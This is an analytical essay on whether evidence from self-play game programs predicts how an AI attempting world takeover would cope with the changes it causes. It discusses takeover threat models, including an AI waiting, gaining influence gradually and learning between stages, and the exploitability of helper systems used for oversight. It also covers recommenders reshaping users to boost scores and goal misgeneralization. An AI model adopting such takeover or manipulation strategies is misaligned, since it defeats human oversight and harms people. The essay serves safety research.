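# Does game self-play show how an AI would fare in a world it changes?

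## The argument from games and what it is meant to show

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It has produced players stronger than any human at Go, chess and other games. Researchers have since beaten some of these programs with opponents that play badly by any ordinary standard and win only by provoking a particular mistake.

Both facts bear on a dispute about how an AI would fare if it tried to seize control of the world. The attempt would change the world, so the AI would have to act in circumstances unlike those in which it trained. It might cope if the strength of self-play programs carries over, but if their weakness carries over, it might break down before it could do catastrophic harm. Neither inference from Go to the world is obviously sound, and both depend on how the programs learn.

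### How a program learns Go from itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A *policy* is a rule that takes the current state and returns an action. Janson (2024) gives the example of a driving system that maps a camera image to a steering direction, in *Two-Player Games*, a set of lecture slides for a Harvard course. A Go policy maps the arrangement of stones to a probability for each legal move. A *value estimate* is a single number that forecasts the result from that position. It is near +1 if the player to move is almost certain to win and near −1 if that player is almost certain to lose. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, uses one neural network to output both the move probabilities and the value estimate.

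The program runs a *tree search* before each move instead of simply playing the move that the policy rates highest. It tries out promising moves on an internal board, then the likely replies, then the replies to those, and uses the value estimates of the positions it reaches to revise its rating of the first move. The search mostly explores branches that the policy rates as probable or that have looked good so far. Tree search works best when the program has a model of its environment (in Go, the rules) and when moves have nearly certain results. Chance events multiply the branches until the search yields little information.

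Self-play joins these parts in a loop. The program plays a game against a copy of itself, searching before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the moves the search selected and its value estimates come closer to the actual results. A better network improves the next search, which also makes the next opponent stronger. The process needs no human games. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that AlphaZero started from scratch and outperformed AlphaGo Zero, the program that had beaten an earlier champion 100 games to zero. It also reported that AlphaZero, given the rules of chess and shogi (Japanese chess), quickly learned to defeat the best specialised programs for those games.

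All of these are *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. This gives self-play much of its appeal, since an opponent copy that plays to win also plays to exploit every error. Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at Berkeley, told Filan (2020) in an interview that one would expect policies trained this way to be robust already, because throughout training they faced an opponent that was trying to beat them.

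### Distribution shift, and shift that a system causes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it meets in use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried most about bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable, where the system gives no sign that its situation is unlike those it was trained in.

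In *self-caused shift*, the system's own actions produce the difference, whereas somebody else carried that robot to the factory. The technical name, "auto-induced distributional shift", comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A crash-prediction program trained on summer data faces distribution shift when it snows, but it did not cause the snow. A collision alarm that works well does cause a shift in its own data, and a welcome one, because drivers heed the alarm and avoid the collisions it predicts.

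Their main example is a news recommender whose designers score it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. If x is the user and y is the article the user clicks, the recommender can alter P(x), the mix of people who visit (*covariate shift*), for instance by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory stories. It can also alter P(y|x), what a given person wants to read (*concept shift*). Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones it can satisfy more easily.

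A system may not act on such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. They built two very small tests to tell these cases apart.

In the first, a program forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast is zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number reduces the variance of the other at the next step. The program can therefore make the other number easier to forecast later by forecasting just above 0.5 now, which raises its expected loss on the current number from 1 to about 1.25.

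The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so constant defection yields −1/2 per round and constant cooperation yields 0. The designers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so an agent that cooperates anyway has found the incentive to influence later rounds.

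Plain learning algorithms almost never failed either test. When the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often failed both tests, although the loss and the reward stayed the same. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the worth of each action, failed the second test in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

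The same contrast appeared in a simulated news site. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and they changed both the audience and its interests faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Only learners above about 60 per cent accuracy showed the extra drift. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier changes, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but did not work on the news site.

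The simulation is a toy model designed to allow drift. Still, its recommenders moved their world towards conditions in which they performed better, whereas one would naturally expect self-caused shift to lead a system into unfamiliar conditions. They also kept learning as the world changed, which a system with fixed parameters could not do.

The most extreme case is an AI that takes control of resources and institutions. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical AI called Alex, whose developers release it with access to the internet. Many copies of Alex then rapidly advance technology and make other major changes to the world. As humans lose control, Alex tries to gain full control of its environment and its rewards. No training data could describe such a world in detail, because it does not exist until the copies create it.

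### The claim at stake

From this extreme case one can build an argument that takeover is less dangerous than it looks:

1. An attempt to take over the world changes the world radically.
2. The changed world lies outside the AI's training distribution.
3. AI systems fail outside their training distribution.
4. Therefore the attempt fails early, before it does catastrophic harm.

The numbered form is a reconstruction of an argument that circulates in informal online debate about AI risk. One version holds that an AI's ability to achieve its goals will generalise as badly as its goals do, and that any plan for world domination includes steps for which there is no practice data, such as running a secret global conspiracy. On this view, takeover is much more like driving, where freak events delayed self-driving cars for years, than like Go, where a program can practise against itself at machine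 speed. The proponent accepts that takeover may be possible, but claims that AI systems able to attempt it will arrive well before systems able to succeed, and that the failed attempts will alert people to the danger.

Critics in the same debate reply that a capable AI would know which skills it had never practised. It could avoid plans that need them, or wait until it had acquired them. This reply challenges premise 1 as much as premise 3, since a patient AI might gather wealth and influence by ordinary means for years and leave the radical changes until last.

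The argument is also invalid as it stands, because an AI that eventually fails need not fail early. It could competently cripple a country's power supply and then be very bad at running what remained. So the argument needs the further premise that the AI would stop being competent before the worst of the harm was done.

Premise 3 has a different fault, which is that it does not hold universally. Go has far more positions than any program can visit, so nearly every long game reaches a position the program has never seen, and the program still plays well there. A defender of the premise must mean that systems fail when they are far enough outside their training, or outside it in the wrong direction. Evidence from games might help establish how far is too far and which directions are wrong.

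### Two inferences from the same programs

The *robustness inference* uses self-play against premise 3. In premises:

- R1. A self-play agent constantly changes the situations it faces, both by its moves and by training the opponent it will meet next.
- R2. Agents trained in this way became superhuman, so they coped with the shifts they caused.
- R3. An AI that reshapes the world also faces shifts that it causes.
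- R4. Therefore such an AI would cope too.

There is something to R1 and R2. Krueger and colleagues remark that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward for its actions, designers typically encourage self-caused shift as a means to better performance. A Go program that steers the game into positions it handles well is doing its job. The weight falls on R3, which treats "shifts that it causes" as one kind of thing on the board and in the world. But an agent can cause a change without having met anything like the result, and the inference needs some reason to think that training covered the results as well as the causing. (What self-play does cover, and the formal models of the process, belong to the account of how agents cope with their own changes.)

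The *fragility inference* uses game programs in support of premise 3:

- F1. Programs that beat every ordinary opponent can collapse when an opponent leads them into positions that self-play did not prepare them for.
- F2. They collapse although the rules, the board and the goal are exactly those of training.
- F3. An AI that reshapes the world goes further from its training than any odd position in a game.
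- F4. Therefore such an AI would collapse too.

F1 rests on experiments with *adversarial policies*, strategies trained to beat one particular opponent by provoking its errors. Gleave described to Filan experiments in which the victims were simulated robots trained by self-play for at least 500 million time steps, while the attackers needed no more than 20 million. One attacker, a goalkeeper in a penalty shootout, fell over and writhed on the ground without trying to block the ball, and the kicker often failed to kick it. Gleave explained that self-play explores only a small part of the space of possible policies, and that two copies can share a blind spot that playing each other gives them no incentive to fix. These robots were not superhuman, but the same weakness was later found in KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

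*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) extends the lesson from games to AI in general. It suggests that systems far more capable than today's may well remain exploitable, because worst-case performance keeps lagging behind average performance. Most plans for controlling a powerful system rely on helper systems, and it predicts that many of those plans will fail if the helpers can be exploited. The early-failure argument uses F1 as a reason to think that fragile AI may be bad at taking over the world, but the main published use of F1 is as a warning that fragile AI may also be bad at guarding against an AI that tries.

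The two inferences start from the same body of work. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, state both facts in consecutive sentences: self-play often yields superhuman performance in zero-sum games, and highly capable policies can fail catastrophically against an opponent trained explicitly to beat them. The facts do not conflict, because they concern different quantities. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ. "Superhuman" is a claim about u(π, σ) averaged over the opponents a program is likely to meet. *Exploitability* concerns the single worst one:

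exploitability of π = v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

where v, the value of the game, is the score that perfect play guarantees. A program could win 99 games in 100 against strong professionals and still lose nearly all of them to one peculiar opponent. Its average would be superb and its exploitability close to the maximum.

The dispute therefore depends on whether average or worst-case performance better predicts how an AI would do in a transformed world. If the new circumstances are like a random draw from a broad range of difficulties, average performance is the better guide and the robustness inference is stronger. The fragility inference is stronger if they are like the one opponent that finds the flaw. Most of the differences between games and the world matter because they affect which measure is the better guide.

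### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

Even a sound case for premise 3 would support the reassuring conclusion only if "fail" is used in the right sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a system that behaved well in training can go wrong elsewhere. It can act incompetently (*capability misgeneralization*), or it can competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend (*goal misgeneralization*). The paper's example of the second is an agent that had to collect keys to open boxes. In a new setting, it kept skillfully collecting keys even though most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes.

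*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the second notion precisely. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in the test setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. This definition excludes failures that occur only because the model lacks those capabilities.

An AI's failure outside training would limit a catastrophe only if the AI became incompetent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal can use those abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that loses its abilities may simply fail to do anything useful. A designer would count both as failures. Someone who defends premise 3 with examples of capable agents pursuing the wrong goal has therefore shown that AI can be dangerous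 in new surroundings, and has given no reason to think the harm would be limited.

Progress may also remove failures caused by incompetence while leaving those caused by pursuing the wrong goal. A planner can have two parts, a model that predicts the results of actions and a model that scores those results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that better predictions reduce incompetence. But if the scoring is biased, they also make the planner more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Any safety that came from the planner's fragility would then shrink as engineers made routine improvements.

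More recent evidence gives some support to the incompetence side. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose or fell with model size depending on the experiment, so they doubt that scale alone will eliminate it, and they think AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

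That is a reason to take premise 3 seriously, though an industrial accident can be very large. The measure also fits the game evidence poorly. A Go program that falls for the same trick every time makes an error with almost no variance, so it would count as coherent, even though it is misjudging the position rather than pursuing some other goal. Low incoherence is therefore compatible with either a wrong goal or a lack of competence. The game defeats are plainly failures of competence, so they are at least the right kind of evidence for the fragility inference.

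### Where games and the world differ

Both inferences move from games to the world, and five differences could break either of them.

- **Payoffs.** In Go one side's gain is the other's loss, while most dealings in the world mix conflict with common interest.
- **A search for flaws.** The attackers that beat game programs practised at length against a *frozen victim*, a system that does not learn during the attack, while a merely unfamiliar world does not look for anyone's weak points.
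- **Rules.** The rules of Go stay the same however strangely the stones lie, while an AI that remakes institutions and technology may change the regularities on which its own plans depend.
- **Restarts.** A self-play program can lose millions of games and begin again from an empty board (a *reset*), while some actions in a takeover could not be undone or tried twice.
- **Opponents.** A game always supplies an opponent, while an AI attempting takeover might meet nobody able to find its flaws and use them in time.

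## How self-play copes with changes the agent itself causes

A Go program that trains by self-play changes the opponents and positions it faces. If it learns to defend corners better, the copy it plays next also defends them better, and the games reach positions that the earlier version would never have reached. Programs trained this way still became superhuman, which is the strongest reason to think an AI could also cope with changes it causes in the world. Whether the success carries over depends on what allowed the programs to cope.

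### Where the training games come from

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) details AlphaZero's training loop. The network outputs move probabilities, p, and a value estimate, v. Training repeats four steps.

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have a high probability under p, lead to positions with a high v, and have had few visits so far. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which tends to be better than p.
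2. The program draws a move from π and plays it, for both sides in turn, until the game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Random noise, added to p at the start of each search, makes it try some moves that it would otherwise ignore.
3. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss that compares p and v with π and z.
4. The program plays its next games with the new parameters.

The loss in step 3 is

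(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a. The first two terms pull v towards z and p towards π, and the last keeps the parameters small.

The self-caused shift occurs between steps 3 and 4. When two copies of the program with parameters θ play each other, they produce a mix of positions, d(θ). Step 3 fits the network to positions from d(θ), which changes θ to θ′. Both players now choose different moves, so the next games produce a different mix, d(θ′). Those games are also the next training data, so the program learns from the results of each improvement almost as soon as it has made it.

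Self-play games reflect changes in the agent after a very short delay. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go over 700,000 updates, or about 30 games per update. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with its best network so far and replaced that network only when a newer one beat it by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played with its latest parameters.

Silver and colleagues tracked part of this shift in chess. They plotted how often the twelve openings most popular with human players appeared in AlphaZero's self-play games during training. AlphaZero discovered all twelve by itself, and their shares changed over time. It also defeated Stockfish, a conventional champion chess program, in games that started from each of these openings. AlphaZero had never trained against Stockfish, so its skill extended beyond playing copies of itself. But it had often played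 all twelve openings in training, so the matches tested how it handled an unfamiliar opponent more than how it handled unfamiliar positions.

Self-play also keeps each shift small. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a curriculum of gradually harder challenges. The two players are always at the same level, so the program never has to jump from beginners' games to champions'.

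Once training ends, the program's parameters no longer change, so it can't learn from a strange position during a match. It has to rely on what it has already learned and on its search, which uses the exact rules of the game. Silver and colleagues suggest that the search also tolerates errors in the value estimate v, because it averages over many positions and the errors tend to cancel. But they cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges every position of a certain kind in the same way, averaging doesn't remove the error.

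Premise R2, that self-play agents coped with the shifts they caused, is true, but the conditions made this much easier. The agents trained on the results of every shift, the shifts came in small steps, and the rules they used for search were exactly right.

### Learning from somebody else's record

A learner that only studies a fixed record does not get this help. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, the earliest version of AlphaGo relied partly on such a record, learning initially from databases of games. AlphaGo Zero replaced these with self-play.

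A program that imitates a database of expert games learns from the positions that experts reach. If it makes one odd move, it reaches a position that experts avoid. The database has few examples of what to do there, so the program is more likely to err again, and a second error takes it further from the positions in the database.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell on how much this can cost. The learner acts for T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the expert's own behaviour produces. Then

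cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

The square appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra loss can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next. Their formula describes a chain in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip cancels it. For the same T and ε, it gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times the figure of 0.1. For a longer task with T = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, so it no longer guarantees anything.

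Many learners do much better than this worst case. Silver and colleagues mention DeepChess, which learned from a database of human games to compare positions and reached a strong grandmaster level. It also used a conventional search, and a search under exact rules can catch many errors before a move is played. Compounding errors also matter less when the learner has little influence on its own inputs. Ross and colleagues had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, with its previous guess as one of the inputs. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and their remedy for compounding errors raised this only to 85.5 per cent.

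### Collecting data under the learner's own policy

The remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on an expert's demonstration of the task. It then performs the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it encountered. These corrections are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A learner trained only on a human's driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 iterations of one lap each, and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always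 jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free.

After enough iterations, the bound for DAgger is

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

This grows with T instead of T². The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1u, leaving the constant aside. If the expert can correct a mistake within about ten steps, u is about 10 and the extra cost is at most about 1. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is 100 and the extra cost can again reach 10, as it can for the plain imitator. Ross and colleagues accept that in this worst case collecting the learner's own data does not improve the guarantee.

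The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is defined differently for DAgger, as the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations that the successive learners visited. These situations are more varied than those the expert visits, so a low error rate is harder to achieve.

AlphaZero's training has the same structure without a human. Its own play determines which positions enter the data, and its search supplies a better move for each one. In the Mario experiment, too, the expert was a planning program, with full access to the game's internal state, that could simulate the exact result of any action. The corrections in both cases are reliable because the simulator is accurate. An AI in a transformed world would need some comparable source of corrections, and human experts would have no experience of that world either.

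### Predictions that change what they predict

In kart racing, the learner affects which situations it meets, but the track does not change in response to its steering policy. Many real environments do change in response to an agent's policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions *performative*.

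D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes a distribution D that stays the same whatever the model does. Here, each retraining fits a model to D(θ), and using that model creates a new distribution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit for the distribution it creates, so that retraining would return the same model.

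In a simple case, the average outcome is a + bθ, where θ is the number that the model predicts. The coefficient b measures how strongly the world responds to the prediction. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average outcome under the old one:

θ(next) = a + b × θ(now)

With a = 1 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions develop as follows.

| Retraining | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = −1.5 |
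|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 | 3.44 |

With b = 0.5, the predictions settle at 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With b = 1.5, the point −2 is also stable in this sense, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5, so the predictions move further and further away. With b = −1.5, they swing back and forth more and more widely. The learner fits its latest data perfectly in all three columns, which differ only in how strongly the world responds.

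The general condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove has the same form. Let s be the sensitivity of the environment: a change of size 1 in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most s, where distance means the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let β be an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

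s < γ/β

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes s < 1. In the example, this means b lies between −1 and 1.

If any part of the condition fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles, but it can still settle in others. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender and 18,357 loan applicants who altered three of their ten recorded features to get better scores. Retraining by small gradient steps settled when the sensitivity was low, even though none of the sensitivities they tried met the theoretical condition for that method. AlphaZero also trained successfully, although the theorem does not apply to it because the loss of a deep neural network does not curve upwards everywhere. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that an AI would fail.

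Some environments have no stable point. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. A model that is repeatedly retrained then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restores stability on average, even where the environment responds abruptly, by letting the learner choose at random among several models. In the example above, the learner could choose with equal probability between predicting 0.5 and predicting very slightly less. The outcomes would then be 0 and 1 equally often, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better. Where the original conditions hold, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that one can convert such a mixture into a single stable model.

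A learner can also change its model more gradually. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that slow the pace of retraining to prevent large jumps. Suppose the learner in the example above moves only halfway towards each new answer. This works well when the world counteracts each change, as with b = −1.5, where the predictions go 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settle at 0.4. If the world amplifies each change, as with b = 1.5, the predictions still keep growing, only more slowly.

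Even a learner that settles may not do well. In the contrarian example, the random mixture is stable but its predictions are useless. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal when you count a model's effect on its own data.

A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the gap between stable and optimal models. In it, a higher forecast of heads makes heads somewhat more likely. With one choice of parameters (a bias of 0.2 and a response of 0.2), the stable model forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which is also the true probability. The model with the lowest expected error forecasts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. Some overconfidence reduces its expected error because higher forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of incentive in their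 simulated recommenders. A system that accounts for its own influence may therefore do better than retraining suggests, by steering the world towards a condition that suits it.

### When the environment responds to a policy

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem over many steps. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a framework in which both the reward and the probability that an action leads from one state to another depend on the policy in use. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where neither depends on the policy.

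Self-play falls between a fixed environment and one that changes with the agent. The rules of Go are fixed, but each player's environment includes the opponent, who improves whenever the player does. The environment therefore responds to the player's policy, but in a way that is very convenient, because the new opponent is just another copy of the program that it can play against immediately.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what a learner can achieve if the environment may respond in any way. For each episode, the learner draws a policy at random from a mixture. The mixture is *globally stable* if no alternative policy would have scored better, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. It is *locally stable* if no improvement is possible when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it.

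A simple learning rule reaches local stability however the environment responds, with a remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Global stability, however, can be impossible. Mandal constructs a chain of decisions in which each step offers one safe action and one slightly risky one, and the environment chooses which is safe so that the deployed policy does worse. Some mixture is locally stable in this chain, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

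A program that trains on its own games learns about the states that its own policy visits. It can have little room to improve in those states and still be weak in states that a different policy would reach. Gleave found weaknesses of this kind in simulated robots.

Mandal also proves a guarantee for environments that respond only to a limited extent. Let r be the largest amount by which any policy can shift the probabilities of the next state away from a common reference (adding up the absolute differences), and let d be the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. However long the learner trains, the guarantee leaves room for a shortfall of

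d × r / (1 − d)³

For a discount factor of d = 0.9 and r = 0.1, this bound is 90. The highest possible total score at that discount factor is 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It begins to rule something out only when r falls below about 0.011, where the choice of policy shifts roughly half of one per cent of the probability. A social response to an attempted takeover would shift far more.

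This is again a limit on what anyone has proved. Mandal's matching negative result, which applies to a learner with limited experience of its own trajectories, shows only that some environments make a shortfall of about 0.11 out of 10 unavoidable at the same values. The theory doesn't settle what happens between 0.11 and 10, which depends on the particular environment.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the response will grow as AI becomes more capable. The more aggressively a system exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, and the sooner the regularity disappears. In the paper's opening scenario, rival booking agents make phantom reservations, restaurants overbook in reply, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables. In the worked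 example, b would rise with capability, which could move a system from the column that settles to one that does not. This is a position paper and does not measure the effect, but it cites real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high by adapting to each other.

### What the remedy needs outside games

To benefit from the self-play remedy, an AI that reshapes the world must first be able to sample the situations its changes create. Before a takeover, it cannot sample the world that would follow. But if it gained influence gradually, it could learn from each stage before moving on to the next, as a self-play program learns from a series of slightly stronger opponents. The inference that the AI would be robust is therefore more plausible for a slow takeover than for a sudden one.

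The samples also have to arrive soon enough. Suppose an AI acts for 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, and something corrects its errors every 10 steps, returning it to familiar situations. The quadratic bound then applies separately to ten 10-step stretches, and the total falls from 100² × 0.001 = 10 to 10 × (10² × 0.001) = 1. An AI that keeps learning might correct its errors this often. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI's policy in days, while human institutions take months or years to adapt. A system with frozen parameters lacks this speed advantage unless it can correct itself by reasoning about what it observes.

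Today's methods also don't train AI on the world's reactions the way self-play trains a program on its opponent's. Trivedi and colleagues describe the usual sequence as pretraining on a static body of text, further training against a frozen reward model, and tuning on fixed tests. The text, the reward model and the tests all stay the same as the system improves.

Each sample must have a bearable cost. The kart in the racing game went back to the middle of the track after every fall, and in almost every one of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go one of the two copies lost, with no lasting harm to either. The factor u measures what such failures cost. An AI that revealed its intentions by one wrong move, and so lost its access to computers, would have a u close to the whole length of its plan, and practice would protect it very little. (The price of real-world samples is a subject of its own.)

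Finally, the response to the AI must not be too strong. A takeover attempt could meet almost no response while hidden and a massive one once discovered, and such jumps break the assumption of limited sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that D(θ) is fixed over time, so that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption would fail if people remembered an earlier attempt and prepared for the next. But an AI that had already removed most of its opposition would face a weaker response than before, and retraining might solve its remaining problems.

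These conditions remove much of the support self-play seemed to give premise R3, which treats all self-caused shifts alike. Self-play is good evidence that an agent can keep up with changes it causes in small steps when feedback is quick and easy to get, but it gives very little evidence about a single large change that is new to the agent. This supports the fragility inference less than one might expect. An AI without the remedy lacks one known way of coping, but people also act in situations nobody has practised, and they often succeed by planning ahead or by choosing steps they can reverse.

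## What a zero-sum game guarantees and what is lost outside it

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match without having trained against it. For a self-play program, any opponent other than a copy of itself is a distribution shift, which could weaken its play. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that such programs still play well because their games are competitive. If so, some of the success that premise R2 attributes to self-play is due to the games' payoffs. That success may then not carry over to situations where the parties' interests partly align.

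### The minimax theorem

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average score in a two-player zero-sum game when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses strategy y. The opponent's score is −u(x, y). A strategy may be *mixed*, which means that it chooses among actions with set probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many actions

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

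On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, the opponent commits and she picks her best reply. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Surprisingly, the two sides are equal, so a player with the right mixture loses nothing by announcing it in advance. Their common value, v, is the value of the game.

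A strategy that achieves the maximum on the left scores at least v on average against every opponent, so the player doesn't need to know who the opponent is, how it trained or what it will do. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy plays each move with probability one third, and v is 0. It breaks even on average against both a world champion and a child who always plays rock. The guarantee is only a minimum, since always playing paper would beat the child in every game.

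The theorem also covers Go if we count each complete plan for a game as a single action. There are finitely many such plans, though far too many to list.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired. Suppose one laboratory trains an equilibrium strategy for the first player and another trains one for the second. The first strategy guarantees the first player an expected payoff of at least v, the value of the game, and the second strategy limits that payoff to at most v, so the expected payoff is v. Neither laboratory needs to know which equilibrium the other found.

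### Exploitability

A player whose strategy falls short of equilibrium can lose to an opponent who knows how to exploit it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper will gain an average of 0.25 points per round.

| Opponent always plays | Player's average score per game |
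|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0 |
| Paper | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25 |

The opponent cannot do better by mixing, because a mixture averages the rows. The worst case is −0.25 and the value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per game. The same player breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random and comes out ahead against one who favors scissors. The player loses on average only to opponents who play too much paper.

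### Which forms of self-play reach equilibrium

In the most naive form of self-play, each new version learns the best reply to the version before it. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the one before, but none is harder to exploit than the first.

*Fictitious play* fixes this by replying to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to equilibrium. Suppose two copies start with rock, and each repeats its last move when two moves are equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on.

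| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

The copies never stop cycling between moves, and their runs of the same move get longer. But each run makes up a smaller share of all the rounds played, so the overall frequency of each move approaches a third.

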